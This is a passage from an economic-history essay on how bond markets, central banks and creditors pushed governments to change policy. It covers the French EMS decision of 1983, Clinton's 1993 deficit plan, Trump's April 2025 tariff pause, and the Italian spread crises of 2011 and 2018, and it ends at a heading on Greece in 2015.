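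Guigou's point about foreign debt was serious, though she was arguing for one side. If France owed the whole 90 billion in foreign currency, a 20% fall in the franc would have added 22.5 billion francs to the debt. Floating the franc would have freed France from having to defend a particular rate, but France would still have had to pay for its trade deficit, and imports would at first have cost more. The disagreement was about how far the franc would fall and how soon exports would respond, which nobody could know in advance.

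Fabius was a key figure because he belonged to the evening visitors but had the same elite civil-service training as many of their opponents. One of his advisers was following the franc closely. By the last days before the decision, Fabius and Pierre Bérégovoy, the social affairs minister, had backed away from leaving the European Monetary System. This weakened the case for floating the franc just as Mitterrand had to choose.

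Mitterrand also had to find out what Germany would offer. He wanted it to raise the mark by 8% or 9% while France kept the franc's value unchanged. On 17 March Gerhard Stoltenberg, the German finance minister, flew to a military airfield near Paris and entered the presidential palace by a side door, so that markets would not learn of the talks. He offered to raise the mark if France also devalued. Finance ministers then bargained in Brussels for about 48 hours, and the French side threatened to leave the EMS. Crosland had wanted to use a similar tactic in 1976, by threatening the IMF with import restrictions.

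The compromise on 21 March raised the mark by 5.5% and lowered the franc by 2.5%. A mark now cost 8.2% more in francs, which was roughly the change Mitterrand had asked for, but he had to accept part of it as a French devaluation. France also received a large Community loan. In return for the German concession, Delors announced the austerity plan four days later. So besides facing pressure from dealers, who had made no demands, France was bargaining with partners who could ease that pressure and ask for something in exchange.

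Accounts of Mitterrand's intentions conflict. Michel Camdessus, then director of the French Treasury, credits Delors's advice for the decision to stay in CVCE's *Interview with Michel Camdessus (Paris, 8 October 2015)* (2015). Védrine says that Mitterrand weighed the two options for four days, then pretended to be undecided in order to get more from the Germans. But Halas (2023), in *Changement d'opinion sur l'intégration européenne*, argues that Mitterrand firmly intended to leave at first, and stayed because Mauroy refused to carry out a withdrawal, the balance among his advisers shifted and Germany proved willing to help. In Halas's account, every outcome was possible until 21 March. Mauroy's refusal is hard to explain if everyone knew that Mitterrand was bluffing.

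### How the advisers changed sides

Eloire studied how austerity went from a minority view to the majority one inside the government. He used about 170 documents from the archives of presidential advisers, along with memoirs and journalists' accounts, to identify 34 people who took part in the debate. In May 1981, 14 of them favoured stimulus and 6 favoured austerity. By June 1982, 11 favoured stimulus and 17 austerity, and by March 1983 the split was 9 to 21. That month, 8 people still favoured leaving the EMS and 16 opposed it.

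The number of people with no known position fell from 14 to 4 over the same period, so some of austerity's 15 extra supporters may have kept quiet in 1981, or left no record of their views, rather than changed their minds. Most of the increase in support had happened by June 1982, nine months before the final crisis.

Eloire explains the shift partly by how the advisers worked together. At first the supporters of austerity were scattered across the president's office, the prime minister's office and the finance ministry. From late 1981 François-Xavier Stasse, Jean Peyrelevade and Philippe Lagayette, who each worked in one of those offices, began to coordinate. Between 1981 and 1983 the share of possible working links that existed among supporters of austerity rose from 11% to 36%, while among supporters of the alternative it fell from 24% to 20%.

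This probably helped them win the argument, since they could all give the same answer to Mitterrand's proposals. It is harder to show that their links changed anyone's opinion. People who already agree are more likely to work together, and Eloire inferred many of the links from the offices people had served in. The advisers were also looking at the same trade and reserve figures, which could have persuaded each of them separately.

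### A gradual change under pressure

Fulla argues that in March 1983 Mitterrand publicly endorsed a policy his government had already been following discreetly. Fulla accepts that this mattered politically, but disagrees with the many historians who call it a U-turn and the some who call it the start of French neoliberalism, a loose term for policies that widen the role of markets and protect them from elected governments. Mauroy had spoken of budgetary discipline in his first policy speech in July 1981, the stimulus was modest, and the government had begun to tighten policy that October. After March 1983 the government kept the social reforms of 1981 and left the nationalised banks and firms in state hands. Its advisers looked to West Germany and treated Margaret Thatcher's Britain as an example to avoid. Extensive financial deregulation came after Fabius replaced Mauroy as prime minister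 in July 1984.

The main rival explanation is that an external constraint forced the change. On this account, a medium-sized open economy that expands while its partners contract will run short of foreign currency if it also tries to hold its exchange rate. "The Economic Consequences of President Mitterrand" (1986), by the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Charles Wyplosz, became a standard reference for this view.

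The two accounts can be reconciled. Fulla's dates show that the change was gradual, but each round of tightening came at about the same time as a devaluation. If ministers had acted only because they preferred lower spending, their measures would not have needed to follow the franc's crises so closely. Some ministers did want austerity from the start, and pressure on the franc strengthened their case. It also seems to have determined when the government adopted the policies they wanted.

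France had too few reserves to continue its expansionary policies inside the EMS, but this external constraint does not explain why it stayed in. Mitterrand defended the decision on television on 23 March, saying he did not want to isolate France from the European Community. He also valued close relations with West Germany during the Cold War.

Notes that Halas found in the archives, and that Fulla describes, suggest that how much harm leaving the EMS would do also depended on timing. In late July 1983 Stasse, who had been one of the best-known advocates of staying, advised Mitterrand to take France out quietly during the summer holidays. He argued that the franc was now stable enough for France to leave and pursue its own industrial policy, and added that Guigou agreed. When Halas asked him about the notes decades later, Stasse said he did not remember them.

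## The United States in 1993 and April 2025: a deficit plan and a tariff pause

Britain in 1976 and France in 1983 changed course while running short of foreign currency. The United States was not in a crisis when Bill Clinton dropped a promised tax cut in early 1993. Yields on Treasuries (US government bonds) had been falling for more than two years, and Clinton acted on advice about how investors would respond to his budget. Donald Trump retreated under much more visible pressure in April 2025. He suspended most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, during one of the fastest rises in Treasury yields in decades.

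### The advice Clinton received

Ed Yardeni, an American financial economist, coined the phrase "bond vigilantes" in his weekly commentary of 27 July 1983. Investors had underestimated inflation in the 1970s, and in the 1980s they wanted yields high enough to protect them from a repeat, even though inflation was falling. In Yardeni's view, these higher yields slowed growth, which later allowed yields to fall again. He wrote that "if the fiscal and monetary authorities won't regulate the economy, the bond investors will". As he first used the phrase, bond vigilantes could slow the economy without any politician changing policy.

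Clinton won the 1992 election promising to fund public investment, cut middle-class taxes and halve the budget deficit, which had reached $290 billion, or about 4.5% of GDP. In December he met Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank. Bob Woodward describes their conversation in *The Agenda* (1994), an account of Clinton's first year based on interviews with insiders. The Fed was holding its overnight interest rate at 3%, but thirty-year Treasuries yielded more than 7%. Greenspan argued that investors wanted this large premium because they expected big deficits to cause inflation. He said that if the government convinced them deficits would shrink, they would accept lower yields, which would make mortgages and business loans cheaper and help the economy grow.

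The Treasury secretary, Lloyd Bentsen, took the same view, as did Robert Rubin, a former co-chairman of Goldman Sachs who coordinated economic policy in the White House. At a meeting on 7 January 1993, Alan Blinder, another of Clinton's economists, warned that cutting the deficit would take money out of the economy at once, so it would help growth only if long-term rates fell far enough to make up for that. Woodward reports that Clinton, swearing, asked whether his programme and his re-election really depended on the Fed and some bond traders.

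Greenspan was also more than an adviser, since he could raise short-term rates himself if he disliked the budget. A Los Angeles Times columnist (1994) called him the real hero of Woodward's book, so the book's account of his influence should be read with some caution.

### What Clinton dropped and what Congress passed

Clinton gave up the middle-class tax cut in a televised address on 15 February, blaming a deficit that had turned out larger than he expected. He also gave viewers a simple version of Greenspan's argument, telling them that a growing deficit made it harder to borrow for a business or a home (Clinton Library, *Advise the President*). He had another reason to drop the tax cut that didn't depend on bond investors. The outgoing administration had raised its deficit forecasts in January, and a tax cut would have made his own deficit target much harder to meet.

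The resulting budget act passed the House of Representatives by 218 votes to 216 on 5 August. The next day the Senate split 50–50, and Vice President Al Gore cast the deciding vote. No Republican in either chamber voted for the act. The White House put the deficit reduction at $496 billion over five years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares Congress's official estimates, put it at $433 billion. Tax increases accounted for about $240 billion of the reduction. The act raised the top rate of income tax from 31% to 39.6% and added 4.3 cents a gallon to the tax on petrol. It also limited the spending that Congress approves each year.

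Clinton had also asked for a stimulus bill with about $16 billion of immediate spending to create jobs. The House approved it, but Senate Republicans filibustered, and Democrats lacked the 60 votes to end the debate. By late April only $4 billion for unemployment benefits had survived. Yields were lower than in January, so a bond sell-off did not cause the defeat, although opponents did complain that the bill would add to the deficit.

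### Falling yields, then the 1994 sell-off

Long-term rates did fall in 1993, as Greenspan had suggested. The table gives the Fed's monthly averages for the ten-year Treasury yield.

| Month | Ten-year yield | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | 8.9% | Start of a three-year fall |
| November 1992 | 6.9% | Clinton wins the election |
| January 1993 | 6.6% | Clinton takes office |
| March 1993 | 6.0% | First full month after he presents his budget plan |
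| August 1993 | 5.7% | Congress passes the plan |
| October 1993 | 5.3% | Low point |
| November 1994 | 8.0% | Peak of the sell-off |

The economist Dean Baker objects that yields had been falling sharply since 1990. Two percentage points of the 3.6-point fall in the figures above came before the election. The country had been through a recession, and the Fed had cut its overnight rate from about 8% to 3%.

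Investors respond to what they expect Congress to do, though, so the date of the final vote isn't a fair test. The ten-year yield fell by 0.6 percentage points between January and March 1993, when Clinton's plan was taking shape, and that timing fits Greenspan's argument. Slow growth and moderate inflation were also pushing yields down.

On 4 February 1994 the Fed raised its overnight rate for the first time in five years, from 3% to 3.25%, and by November it had reached 5.5%. Ten-year Treasury yields rose more than 2.5 percentage points from their low, partly because some investors had to sell as prices fell. When rates rise, fewer homeowners refinance, so mortgage-backed bonds take longer to pay out and lose more value with each further rise. Their owners sold Treasuries to reduce this risk, and hedge funds that had bought bonds with borrowed money sold too.

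Yields rose well above their level when Clinton took office, even though he was doing what bond investors supposedly wanted. The deficit fell from $255 billion in fiscal 1993 to $203 billion in fiscal 1994. Baker thinks the most obvious explanation for the sell-off is that Greenspan raised interest rates as unemployment fell.

The sell-off does not refute Greenspan's argument that smaller deficits would make long-term rates lower than they would otherwise be, because nobody can observe what rates would have been without the deficit cuts. Greenspan later called deficit reduction a key to the prosperity of the 1990s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The day the red ink started to vanish*. A former member of the Clinton administration argues in *Lessons for Debt Control from Clinton's Success in the 1990s* that the 1993 act raised investment and added perhaps half a percentage point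 a year to growth. Both Greenspan and the former official had helped bring the policy about. Joyce and Meyers, who assessed Clinton's budget record, credit the later surpluses to the strong economy as well as the deficit deals of 1990, 1993 and 1997.

The plan probably lowered yields somewhat in early 1993, but it cannot explain most of the three-year fall. The plan is also weak evidence that investors forced Clinton to change course, because yields were already falling when he gave up the tax cut. He was influenced by a prediction about investors, made by people who mostly favoured smaller deficits anyway. His campaign strategist James Carville joked that year that he would like to be reincarnated as the bond market because it could "intimidate everybody".

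### The week of 2 to 9 April 2025

On 2 April 2025, Trump announced a 10% tariff on nearly all imports from 5 April and higher rates for 57 trading partners from 9 April. Share prices fell, and at first investors bought Treasuries for safety, as they usually do when alarmed. MUFG's *The Bond Market Has Spoken* (2025) shows the ten-year yield falling from 4.17% on 1 April to 3.99% a few days later.

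Then yields turned sharply upwards, and by 9 April the ten-year yield had reached 4.51% after its largest three-day jump since 2001. The thirty-year yield briefly passed 5% that morning. It rose 46 basis points over the week to 11 April, which State Street's *Making sense of the current US Treasury market* calls the largest weekly increase in nearly four decades.

At 1:18 p.m. on 9 April, about thirteen hours after the higher rates took effect, Trump suspended them for 90 days. He kept the 10% tariff and raised the rate on Chinese goods to 125%, so the reversal was partial.

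Trump told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and had seen people "getting a little queasy". His officials gave different accounts. That morning the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had described the bond selling as uncomfortable but normal. After the pause was announced, he said it had been Trump's strategy all along. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the next day that the Treasury market had added a little urgency to a decision that was already close.

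Trump's own remark is the best evidence that bonds mattered, because a president gains little by admitting that investors moved him. The timing also suggests that they mattered. The S&P 500 share index fell by more than 11% in the days after the announcement, according to NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty*, but Trump held out until bonds were falling too. However, business leaders, including Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, were also warning him of a recession. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Bond Vigilantes Hit Another Homerun* gives bond investors full credit, which is unsurprising because Yardeni coined the term "bond vigilantes". Hassett's view that they affected the timing more than the decision is also consistent with what happened.

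The government could still find buyers for its debt. At 1 p.m. that day, minutes before the pause, the Treasury sold $39 billion of ten-year bonds to strong demand. An extra half a percentage point of interest on that sale would cost about $195 million a year, which is trivial for the federal budget. The danger was that investors would keep selling bonds, which would raise mortgage rates and perhaps stop the market from working.

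### Forced sellers and worried holders

Some of the selling came from hedge funds that had little choice. For example, a fund might borrow overnight to buy a ten-year Treasury yielding 4.5% and enter an interest-rate swap, a contract in which it pays a fixed 4% a year and receives the overnight rate. The overnight interest it receives roughly covers the interest on its loan, so it keeps about half a percentage point a year. It also gains if the gap between the Treasury yield and the fixed swap rate narrows. But if the gap widens by a tenth of a percentage point, the position loses about 0.8% of its value. A fund that put up only 2% of the money itself has then lost 40% of its stake, and its lenders may demand cash, forcing it to sell.

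Many funds held this "swap-spread trade" in early 2025 because they expected looser bank rules to make banks buy more Treasuries. After the tariff announcement, the gap widened instead. Roberto Perli, who manages the Fed's bond holdings, said a month later that funds seemed to have closed these trades quickly. He concluded in *Recent Developments in Treasury Market Liquidity and Funding Conditions* (Perli, 2025) that the sales had probably worsened the rise in long-term yields.

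Monin's *Decomposing Hedge Funds' U.S. Treasury Exposures* (2026) gives the best estimate of the size of these positions, based on the funds' regulatory filings. They fell by about $60 billion, a fifth of the total, in April and by another $40 billion in May. By Monin's figures, the April decline equaled only about a quarter of 1% of all privately held Treasuries, but sales of that size can move prices when few others are ready to trade. Perli reports that the volume of orders waiting in the ten-year market fell to about a quarter of its recent level.

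Commentators also blamed the larger "basis trade". In this trade, a fund buys a Treasury with borrowed money and sells a futures contract, which is a promise to deliver such a bond at a set price on a later date. The fund earns the small difference between the two prices, which must close by the delivery date. MUFG lists the unwinding of these trades among the causes, but Perli found no evidence of it. Overnight borrowing stayed available at steady rates, so funds could keep their positions. Traders quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Tariff fears trigger hedge fund unwind and yield spike* (2025) also saw little trouble in the basis trade.

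In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, hedge funds sold a net $173 billion of Treasuries, and the Fed bought bonds on a huge scale to keep the market working. It could have done so again in April 2025, much as the Bank of England did in 2022 when British pension funds were forced to sell. Perli thought trading had become costly but had not broken down. Trump paused the tariffs before anyone found out how much worse conditions had to get for the Fed to step in.

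Other investors probably sold because they had begun to doubt Treasuries themselves. Investors normally accept a slightly lower yield on these bonds because they are safe, easy to sell and likely to gain value when shares fall. Economists call the return they give up the convenience yield. In *Tariff War Shock and the Convenience Yield of US Treasuries*, Acharya and Laarits (2025) find that this yield shrank for long-term Treasuries, which had started to lose value at the same time as shares, but five-year bonds temporarily became a better hedge. They consider this pattern consistent with foreign investors withdrawing from long-term Treasuries and others moving into shorter ones. A Nomura strategist quoted by the reporters Barbuscia and Chavez-Dreyfuss saw signs of heavy foreign selling at the time.

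*Trade Policy Surprises and U.S. Convenience Yields* (Li and Xie, 2026) used tariff bets on Polymarket, an online prediction market, to identify when trade news surprised people. Unexpected tariff increases reduced the convenience yield at every maturity. Tariffs raise revenue, which should reassure bondholders, but the uncertainty they caused had a larger effect.

None of these studies cleanly separates the rise in yields caused by forced selling from the rise caused by doubt. Economists often infer the convenience yield from the gap between Treasury yields and swap rates, and hedge funds widen the same gap when they close swap-spread trades. Most likely, the tariffs made some holders sell and turned the hedge funds' trade into a loss, and the funds' own sales then pushed yields up further. That would help explain why the pause did not fully undo the rise. Two days after it, long-term yields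 were still about 30 basis points above their level on 2 April.

### Tariffs and yields since the pause

Trump raised tariffs on many countries again in August, though often to lower rates than he had announced in April, so Fortune (2025) was premature in May when it credited bond vigilantes with ending the tariffs. Bond investors also failed to stop a large package of tax cuts. In late May, while Republicans were working on the bill, the thirty-year yield reached 5.2%, higher than during the tariff crisis, but Trump still signed the bill in July.

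Judges did more lasting damage to the tariff programme. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the emergency-powers law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs (Anadolu, *Why Trump’s temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next*, 2026). The government had to refund importers, and its monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026 (Wiseman, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, 2026).

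Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a temporary 10% rate and then, on 24 July, with rates of 10% and 12.5% on the country's 60 largest trading partners (WKYU, *A defiant Trump imposes replacement tariffs on biggest U.S. trading partners*, 2026). In late November his trade representative proposed further tariffs on 14 economies. As of early December these had no starting date, and hearings were due in January 2027. *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rainey, 2026) cites a Tax Foundation economist who expects the proposed tariffs to raise the average tariff from 12% to more than 14%, close to its level before the ruling.

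Treasury yields have since climbed well past the level at which Trump retreated. The ten-year yield was about 4.2% in late January 2026. On 10 September it jumped 14 basis points to 4.97%, the day after Trump promised every American adult $5,000 if Republicans won the midterm elections. Richter (2026), in *Bond Market Has a Cow, Treasury Yields Spike across the Board*, estimates that the promise would cost $1.35 trillion and blames it for much of the rise.

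Investors had other reasons to sell. When the yield passed 5% the following week, Financial Express' *10-year Treasury Yield Tops 5%* (2026) pointed to inflation of 3.4%, oil above $107 a barrel during the Iran war, and heavy borrowing by governments and companies building AI. The yield later exceeded 5.3%, its highest since 2002. Cato Institute's *Persistently Higher Treasury Yields Could Add Trillions to the Debt* notes that yields had risen in many countries and that the market's inflation expectations had barely changed. Yields rose much less in Switzerland, which has little debt, suggesting that public finances played some part.

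Bessent responded by selling more short-term debt and using the money to buy back long-term bonds. This can hold down long-term yields without changes to taxes or spending, but the government must then refinance more of its debt soon. About a third of its marketable debt, more than $10 trillion, was already due within a year. Each additional percentage point of interest on that amount costs about $100 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of GDP.

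On 3 December the ten-year yield was 5.06% and the thirty-year yield was 5.40% (More, 2026, *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*). The ten-year yield was about half a percentage point above its April 2025 peak, and the administration was still preparing to raise tariffs. A high yield alone evidently does not make Trump retreat. In April 2025, by contrast, yields had risen by half a percentage point in three days, right after a single announcement that he could suspend within an afternoon.

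## Italy in 2011 and 2018: two governments under pressure from spreads

Silvio Berlusconi resigned as Italy's prime minister in November 2011 during a sell-off of Italian bonds. The Fed could have bought Treasuries if trading in them had broken down in April 2025. Italy had no such protection because it borrowed in euros, and only the European Central Bank (ECB), which answers to no single government, could buy its bonds without limit. In 2018 a coalition of two populist parties also alarmed bond investors, but it stayed in office and gave up only part of one deficit target. Italians followed both crises through *lo spread*, the gap between Italian and German ten-year bond yields.

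### The letter of August 2011

Italy owed about €1.9 trillion in the summer of 2011. Parliament had passed an austerity plan in July, but investors kept selling, and on 4 August the spread reached 389 basis points. The next day Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president, and Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy and Trichet's chosen successor, wrote privately to Berlusconi. They told him that "pressing action" was essential to restore investors' confidence (Trichet and Draghi, 2011, *Trichet e Draghi*).

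In its letter to Italy, the ECB asked for a balanced budget by 2013, a year earlier than planned, and The Independent reports that most of the adjustment was to come from spending cuts. Business Recorder's *Confidential ECB letter to Italy published in Italian press* lists further requests, including a higher retirement age for women in the private sector and more competition in local services and the professions. The ECB also asked for changes to employment law and pay bargaining. It set a deadline of the end of September, according to the BBC's *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts*.

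The two central bankers did not offer to buy bonds in return, or give even a "minimal signal" that they would, according to a newspaper cited by ForexLive (2011). But Berlusconi could hardly have missed the connection. The ECB had announced purchases of Irish and Portuguese bonds one day before the letter, and both markets had steadied at once (Jacobin, *Dear Prime Minister*, 2018). Berlusconi promised on the evening of 5 August to balance the budget by 2013. Two days later the ECB (2011) welcomed the announcement and called for "decisive and swift implementation", and on 8 August it began buying Italian bonds.

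The ECB was therefore acting much like a creditor setting terms, as the IMF had in Britain in 1976, but without a signed agreement, which made the terms harder to enforce. Business Recorder says Berlusconi's government put most of the recommendations in place immediately, but that seems overstated. By 3 September Trichet was pressing Rome again, because the divided cabinet had failed to pass clear measures and yields had been rising all week (Equipo Nizkor's *ECB's Trichet presses Italy on budget targets* (2011)).

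### How a larger deposit forces sales

Yields kept climbing in October, although the ECB was still buying bonds. On 9 November the five-year yield passed 7% for the first time since the euro began (*Italy Five-Year Yield Tops 7%, Berlusconi to Quit* (2011)), and the ten-year yield reached 7.48% (Calculated Risk, *Italian Bond Yields hit 7.4%* (2011)). Financial Investigator's *BNY Mellon* (2019) puts the peak spread at 558 basis points.

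A change in the rules for borrowing against Italian bonds caused some of that day's selling. Banks and funds often pay for bonds with short-term loans and pledge the bonds as security. A clearing house stands between borrower and lender and repays the lender if the borrower defaults. It demands a deposit, called margin, large enough to cover its likely loss if it had to sell the bonds quickly.

LCH.Clearnet, a large European clearing house, raised this deposit from 6.65% to 11.65% for Italian bonds with seven to ten years to run. A bank financing €1 billion of these bonds would have to increase its deposit from €66.5 million to €116.5 million. If it could not find the extra €50 million in cash, it would have to sell €429 million of the bonds, whatever it thought of Italy's prospects, because its original deposit would now support only €571 million. *Margin Call of 4-5 Billion Euros as Clearing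 House Raises Deposit Requirements* (Mish, 2011) puts the total demand for cash at €4-5 billion.

Those sales could lead to further margin demands. LCH.Clearnet's *Management of Sovereign Credit Risk for RepoClear Service* (2011), a circular from April, raised the extra margin on Portuguese bonds from 25% to 35% because their yields were so far above those of the safest borrowers. At the clearing house's London arm, a gap of 450 basis points triggered such reviews. On the morning of 9 November the Italian gap stood at 443, according to *LCH Clearnet SA raises margin on Italian bonds*. A fall in price could therefore raise the margin, forcing sales that lowered the price again. LCH.Clearnet was limiting its own losses and wanted nothing from Berlusconi, so the episode is a purer example of a structural constraint than the ECB's letter.

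### Why Berlusconi fell

The margin increase cannot have caused Berlusconi's decision to resign, because it took effect a day later. On 8 November the lower house approved the state's accounts for 2010 with only 308 votes. The opposition did not vote, which showed that he was eight short of a majority in the 630-seat chamber. That evening he told the president, Giorgio Napolitano, that he would resign once parliament had passed the budget measures promised to the European Union. The panic on the 9th probably sped up parliament, which passed the measures within four days, and he resigned on 12 November. Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, took office on the 16th with no politicians in his cabinet.

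Defections were the immediate cause, and some of Berlusconi's weakness had nothing to do with bonds. A group of allies had left his party in 2010, and he faced a new round of scandal in the late summer of 2011. But he still won a confidence vote on 14 October with 316 votes. Between then and the vote on the accounts, the main change for the worse was in the bond market. His majority probably broke in November, and not some months later, because investors were selling.

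The ECB could have relieved most of the pressure, but it bought only enough bonds to slow the rise in yields. Jacobin's writers argue that a national central bank would have ended the speculation by buying bonds, and they are probably right that this would have held yields down. Defenders of the ECB can reply that the government was slow to keep its promises in the first week of September, and that unlimited purchases would have removed any reason to keep them. Both sides agree that the ECB's support was conditional in practice. The conditions also gave Berlusconi's opponents, in Italy and abroad, a list of promises to judge him by.

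Monti raised retirement ages and property taxes in December, but the spread was above 500 basis points again in early January. Balduzzi, Brancati and colleagues (2023), in *Political Risk, Populism and the Economy*, date the decisive fall in the weaker countries' spreads to the summer of 2012, after Draghi promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Replacing Berlusconi had not been enough to bring yields down, so investors evidently had other worries as well.

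### The 2.4% budget

The coalition that took office on 1 June 2018 combined the Lega, an anti-immigration party led by Matteo Salvini, with the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party led by Luigi Di Maio. Their programme included a new income benefit and earlier retirement. They proposed Paolo Savona, an economist who had opposed Italy's membership of the euro, as finance minister. While they negotiated, the spread rose from 114 to 282 basis points in just over a month. President Sergio Mattarella refused to appoint Savona, and the parties accepted Giovanni Tria, a more moderate economist.

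Tria recommended a deficit of 1.6% of GDP for 2019, but on 27 September his colleagues overruled him and chose 2.4% (Schroders' *Markets react negatively to Italy’s planned fiscal overshoot* (2018)). Euro members send their draft budgets each October to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The planned deficit was below the EU's ceiling of 3%, but Italy's debt was about 130% of GDP against a limit of 60%, and the previous government had promised a deficit only a third as large. On 23 October the Commission rejected the draft, the first time it had rejected one from a euro member (Steinberg (2021)).

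The table shows the ten-year spread during the dispute. The September, late October and December figures come from Bruegel's *‘Lo spread’* (2019), the 18 October figure from BizJournal Liguria (2018), and the early November figure from The DESK's *No respite for Italian volatility*. Pound Sterling Live reported the calm on 21 November.

| 2018 | Event | Spread in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| End of September | Government sets the 2.4% target | 237 |
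| 18 October | Commission delivers a warning letter | 325, from 309 the day before |
| End of October | Government stands by the rejected draft | 321 |
| 8 November | Commission forecasts a deficit close to 3% | 295 |
| 21 November | Commission says a deficit procedure is justified | Little changed |
| After the December deal | Government accepts 2.04% | 250 |

### What ministers' words did to the spread

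Traders reacted to individual remarks. Before ministers had settled the budget, the two-year spread fell from 211 to 202 basis points within a day on reports that Tria wanted a deficit below 2% and that Salvini had promised to "respect all rules" (MNI's *Italian spread widening reversed*). In the autumn, the ten-year spread climbed back to 300 as Di Maio discussed the budget with reporters, undoing the effect of reassurances the evening before (Blitz Quotidiano's *Governo parla, spread scende. Governo parla, spread sale*). These anecdotes are weak evidence, though, because journalists have little reason to write about a minister's speech that did not move spreads.

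Balduzzi and colleagues tested the link more systematically. They picked 62 dates between 2008 and 2019 on which elections, government formations, budget submissions or other events were likely to produce political news in Italy. For each date, they measured the change in the ten-year spread since the previous day's close, controlling for movements in European shares and in other countries' spreads. An event that widened the spread by one basis point on the day had widened it by between 1.5 and 2 by the end of the week. When they repeated the exercise with random dates, the effect did not persist. Events connected with the populists' rise moved spreads more than other political news.

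In an earlier version of the research, summarised by CEPR, the same economists found that the five-year spread averaged 216 basis points under the coalition, 120 more than in the preceding years. By their rough estimate, about 70 of those 120 points were attributable to political and budget dates.

The size of the planned deficit explains little of the widening in Italy's spread. Tria and his colleagues were arguing over 0.8% of GDP, and Schroders' economists thought the market had overreacted. Investors seem to have feared that Italy would leave the euro and repay them in a weaker currency. Prices of credit default swaps, which insure bondholders against default, support this. Contracts under the 2014 rules also pay out if Italy converts its debt into a new currency, while those under the 2003 rules do not. In mid-November 2018 the newer contracts cost 286 basis points and the older ones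 177, so buyers were paying more than a percentage point a year for the additional protection. The governor of the Bank of Italy, Ignazio Visco, said in May 2019 that fears of default and of euro exit had both widened the spread (ANSA's *Bond spread weighing us down now* (2019)).

### The market or the Commission?

All of this research concerns how politics affected spreads. It is harder to establish whether spreads then changed the government's mind, because the Commission was pressing for the same concession at the same time.

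The Commission's formal means of enforcement was the excessive deficit procedure, which can end in a fine of 0.5% of GDP. Clifford Chance's *Italy's Budget and the EU's Excessive Deficit Procedure* (2018) explains that the procedure is deliberately slow and gives a government several chances to comply. Analysts at FXStreet (2018) thought sanctions might not arrive until the second half of 2019, and the EU had never fined a country under these rules. The coalition enjoyed quarrelling with Brussels and had little to fear from that timetable. Teneo (2018), a consultancy, predicted on the day of the rejection that only a marked increase in market pressure would meaningfully change the budget. Bruegel's economists concluded afterwards that rising yields had persuaded the government to compromise.

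The dates fit that conclusion only loosely. Tria told parliament on 9 October that if the spread went to 400 or 500, "the government will do what it has to do" (AGI (2018)). It never got near 400. Most of the rise came in October, when ministers refused to compromise, and the spread was no higher when they began to give way in late November. A steady spread of about 300 could still have worn them down, since it was raising banks' funding costs month after month. But the Commission's step on 21 November and the need to pass a budget by the end of the year better explain when they settled.

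Bruegel's economists also connect the two kinds of pressure. Since 2012 the ECB had been able to buy the bonds of a country in trouble, but only if that country first obtained a programme from the euro area's rescue fund. The other finance ministers had to approve such a programme unanimously. A government in open conflict with the Commission would find their approval harder to get, so a deficit procedure made Italian bonds riskier long before anyone imposed a fine. If investors reasoned this way, the Commission's threat worked mostly by raising the spread. The spread's lack of movement on 21 November is only weak evidence against this idea, because everyone had expected the announcement for weeks.

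A shorter dispute in 2019 is also consistent with it. The government announced extra measures to avoid a procedure, the Commission backed down on 3 July, and the spread fell 40 basis points in three days. But Draghi had recently hinted at new bond purchases, and Bruegel's economists admit they cannot fully separate the effects.

### A government and a decimal place

The coalition cut its deficit target from 2.4% to 2.04% of GDP, a reduction of about €6.5 billion. Ministers delayed and trimmed the income benefit and the early-retirement scheme but introduced both in 2019. In 2011, by contrast, Italy replaced its prime minister and cabinet and changed much of its pension system, and voters had no say until the 2013 election.

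The pressure was also much weaker in 2018, when the spread peaked at a little over half its 2011 level. The economists writing for CEPR credit the ECB, which was still supplying plentiful money, and banks that had rebuilt their capital and could absorb losses on bonds without cutting off borrowers. Investors doubted Italy but not the whole euro area, and GlobalCapital's *Idiosyncratic Italy shows eurozone’s new strength* noted that Spanish and Portuguese bonds remained steady. Salvini and Di Maio also had a secure majority, which Berlusconi had lost by the end, and could bargain over the deficit.

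### Italian and French spreads in 2026

Italy now pays less to borrow than France. On 2 December 2026 its spread closed at 98 basis points, while France's was about 129 (*Italien-Anleihen*, 2026). In August, when the two countries' yields were almost equal, Scarpellini (2026) warned in *BTP più sicuri degli OAT?* against concluding that Italian bonds had become the safer ones.

The gap opened mainly because French yields jumped. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu proposed €43 billion of budget measures without a majority in parliament (Money.it's *Spread BTP-Bund risale a 120 punti* (2026)). After weeks of street protests, and with a presidential election due in 2027, the French spread reached 174 basis points on 22 October, its widest since November 2011 (BNN Bloomberg's *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026)). Italy's was 119 that day, according to *Euro-Staatsanleihen*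 (2026), a market note on a German investment site.

In a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, Citi economist Giada Giani pointed to a consensus that Europe has stronger institutions than fifteen years ago and is better equipped for a crisis, but said renewed Euroscepticism could be an obstacle. Stronger institutions would help explain why even France's spread stayed far below the level Italy's reached in 2011. They can't explain why Italy pays less than France to borrow, because the same institutions support both countries.

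The usual national explanation is fiscal. Forecasters expect an Italian deficit of about 2.9% of GDP in 2026, while the rating agency S&P expects a French deficit of 5.3% in 2027 without further cuts. Yet S&P rates France higher, at A+ against BBB+. Another instalment of *Euro-Staatsanleihen* suggests that investors value Italy's stable government and budget discipline, but concedes that it has no direct evidence. *Lo spread tra mito e realtà* argues that the spreads of 2011 and 2018 reflected political judgements about euro membership more than the risk of insolvency. On that view, much of the improvement since then would come from investors no longer worrying that Italy might leave the euro.

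Italy pays more on new debt today than it did during its 2018 quarrel with the Commission, even though its spread over Germany is only a third as wide. Its ten-year yield was 3.40% on 8 November 2018 and 4.29% on 2 December 2026. Germany's yield rose from about 0.45% to 3.3% over the same period, which more than offset the narrower spread.

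## Greece in 2015: the central bank's control of emergency lending

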